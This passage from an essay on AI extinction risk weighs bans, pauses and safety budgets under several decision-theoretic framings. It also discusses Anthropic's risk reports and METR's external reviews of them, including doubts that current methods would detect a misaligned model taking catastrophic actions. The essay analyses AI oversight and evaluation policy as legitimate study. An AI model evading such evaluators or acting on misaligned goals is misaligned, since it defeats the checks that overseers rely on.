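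People who doubt parts of the argument will get a lower probability of extinction. Suppose the conclusion depends on four claims, and someone gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The risk is then about 41%, and never building still beats building now even if extinction scores 0. If they give each claim a 50% chance instead, the risk is about 6%, the figure for building now in the three-policy example. At that risk, never building beats building now only if extinction scores below −840, while waiting beats building now only if it scores below −130.

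So the case for a ban depends mainly on a high probability of extinction, and how bad we judge extinction to be matters more as that probability falls. Yudkowsky seems to agree that the case depends mainly on a high probability. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts as a reason to work on existential risk.

The stakes also affect how far governments should go to enforce a ban. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. Suppose enforcement would add a 10% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people, or 500 million expected deaths. If the ban would otherwise remove all the risk from AI, and we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, enforcement is worthwhile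 if the risk of extinction from AI is above 6.25%. At 95%, it would prevent about 15 times as many expected deaths as it caused, but at 1% it would cause about six times as many as it prevented.

Giving weight to future generations lowers the 6.25% figure, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. Lexical priority would lower it to zero if the war itself could not cause extinction, since any reduction in extinction risk would then justify any number of deaths. Readers who find that unacceptable can still support the ban because they think the risk is high, without accepting unlimited deaths to enforce it.

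How long a ban should last is a separate question. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Yudkowsky and Soares object to building it with anything like present methods, a position closer to waiting than to a permanent ban. Lexical priority would favour a permanent ban over waiting if better safety research couldn't make AI much less dangerous, or if humanity faced little danger without AI.

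### Disputed probabilities

Expert surveys can't settle how high the risk is. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified failure to control AI as the cause. Different people answered the two questions, but the second describes a narrower event, so its probability should not be higher.

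Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI the way they estimate other risks. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of many similar accidents, but there are no records of AI wiping out a species like ours. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid because they understand its motion, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest on personal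 judgement, and success at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible risk.

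Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the risk estimates are well founded, but a government that uses no estimate still has to choose a policy. Allowing development to continue is reasonable only if the risk is low enough, and nobody can show that reliably either. Uncertainty can even raise the expected risk. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5%, 5% or 50%, the average is 18.5%, and expected utility is calculated from the average. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the equal weights are as arbitrary as the original 5%. The disagreement is partly about whether a government should need stronger evidence to restrict AI than to permit it. Someone who thinks restrictions need stronger evidence has a reason to prefer inspections and incident reports to a ban, whichever framing they use.

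Evidence from inside AI companies is more specific but has similar problems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 can't tell from these words whether a risk falls below that threshold.

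METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing.

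A reassuring report should change someone's mind more if it was likely to find any danger that existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always gets a "low risk" result. If dangerous models also get this result half the time, seeing it should lower the person's estimate only to about 5.3%. If dangerous models get it 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%.

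A conclusion based on limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

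Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These objections are a reason to want evaluators whose access is set by law, though they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong.

### Estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten

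AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about eight, so a policy should ideally remain the best choice even if the estimates are wrong by about that much. The table shows which policy in the three-policy example ranks first if the original risks of 6%, 4% and 5% are right, and which ranks first if some of them are ten times too high.

| Framing | Original risks | All three a tenth as large | Only building now a tenth as large | Only never building a tenth as large |
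|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Lexical priority, or unbounded utility with 10³² future lives | Wait | Wait | Build now | Never build |
| Expected utility, extinction at 0 | Build now | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| Expected utility, extinction at −1,000 | Wait | Build now | Build now | Never build |
| Risk weighting with p³, extinction at 0 | Wait | Build now | Build now | Never build |

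Bounded utility gives the same results as lexical priority if humanity's future is already at the ceiling.

Under lexical priority, the choice of policy doesn't change if all the risk estimates are wrong by the same factor, because the same policy still has the lowest risk. But the choice is very sensitive to errors in a single estimate. Waiting has an estimated risk of 4% and never building has 5%, so the ranking would reverse if the risk of never building were overestimated by more than a quarter.

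The recommendation from expected utility can also change, but the benefits still count when the risks are close or unclear. With extinction scored at 0, building now ranks first in all four cases. An error in the other direction could change that ranking. If building now actually carried a 60% risk, it would score 44, far below both alternatives.

A rule that ignores small probabilities fails most abruptly near its threshold. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a risk of 1 in 2,000 counts in full, while a risk of 1 in 20,000 is ignored. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would still count if the true risk were a tenth as high. Unbounded utility has the opposite problem, because even a tiny probability can decide the choice. The earlier project that cut extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ would still rank above saving a million people if its effect were 100,000 times smaller.

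Safety budgets are less fragile because a government can adjust them gradually. Suppose unlimited spending could remove half the risk of building now. Each unit of spending lowers the value of survival by one point and removes about 39% of the remaining removable risk. The table gives the best budget in units of spending.

| Utility of extinction | 0.6% initial risk | 6% initial risk | 60% initial risk |
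|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| −1,000 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| −1,000,000 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

With extinction valued at −1,000, a tenfold error in the estimated risk changes the best budget by about five units. Moving extinction from −1,000 to −1,000,000 makes the loss about 900 times larger and adds about 14 units to the budget at a 6% risk. Risk weighting with p² adds about 1.4 units. These changes are fairly small because each further unit of spending removes less risk than the last. People who disagree widely about extinction could therefore settle on a budget between their preferred figures, unless they give extinction lexical priority. Such a compromise is much harder to reach over a permanent ban.

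### When one developer pauses alone

A pause by one company may leave the work to a less careful one. Suppose that whichever of two developers finishes first determines the risk. The careful developer's AI has a 4% chance of causing extinction and its rival's has 8%. If both race, the careful developer has a 60% chance of finishing first:

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 8% = 5.6%

If the careful developer pauses alone, the rival has less reason to hurry and its risk falls to 7%. If both pause long enough to do more safety research, the risk falls to 3%.

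Pausing alone therefore raises the total extinction risk by 1.4 percentage points, and pausing together lowers it by 2.6. Under lexical priority, the careful developer should keep going unless it can get an agreement to pause together. A rule like Jonas's, if it forbids people to create new dangers to humanity, would require the developer to stop even though this makes extinction more likely. Under infinite disvalue, racing and pausing are equally bad.

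*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many organisations measure marginal risk, the difference from some baseline, but choose different baselines. Companies can therefore disagree about how much risk they add. With the same numbers as above, the careful developer reduces risk by racing if the baseline is pausing alone, but the race adds 2.6 points if the baseline is a joint pause. If each company believes it is the careful one, both can conclude that they make the world safer by continuing.

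Suppose instead that the careful developer pauses first and has some chance of persuading its rival to join. Pausing lowers extinction risk if that chance is above 35%. Under expected utility, the chance has to be higher because a joint pause also delays the benefits of AI. If survival is worth 110 with early AI and 105 after a joint pause, the chance has to be above 39% when extinction is valued at −1,000, and above 71% when it is valued at −130. When extinction is valued at 0, pausing is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to join.

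The rival is more likely to join if it can check that the careful developer has paused. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to every leading AI company, and calls this the key step for verifying commitments to slow down. Gyges's objections to METR also matter, since a rival that doesn't trust the evaluators has little reason to stop. A law that applied to both companies would make the agreement easier to enforce, but developers in other countries could continue.
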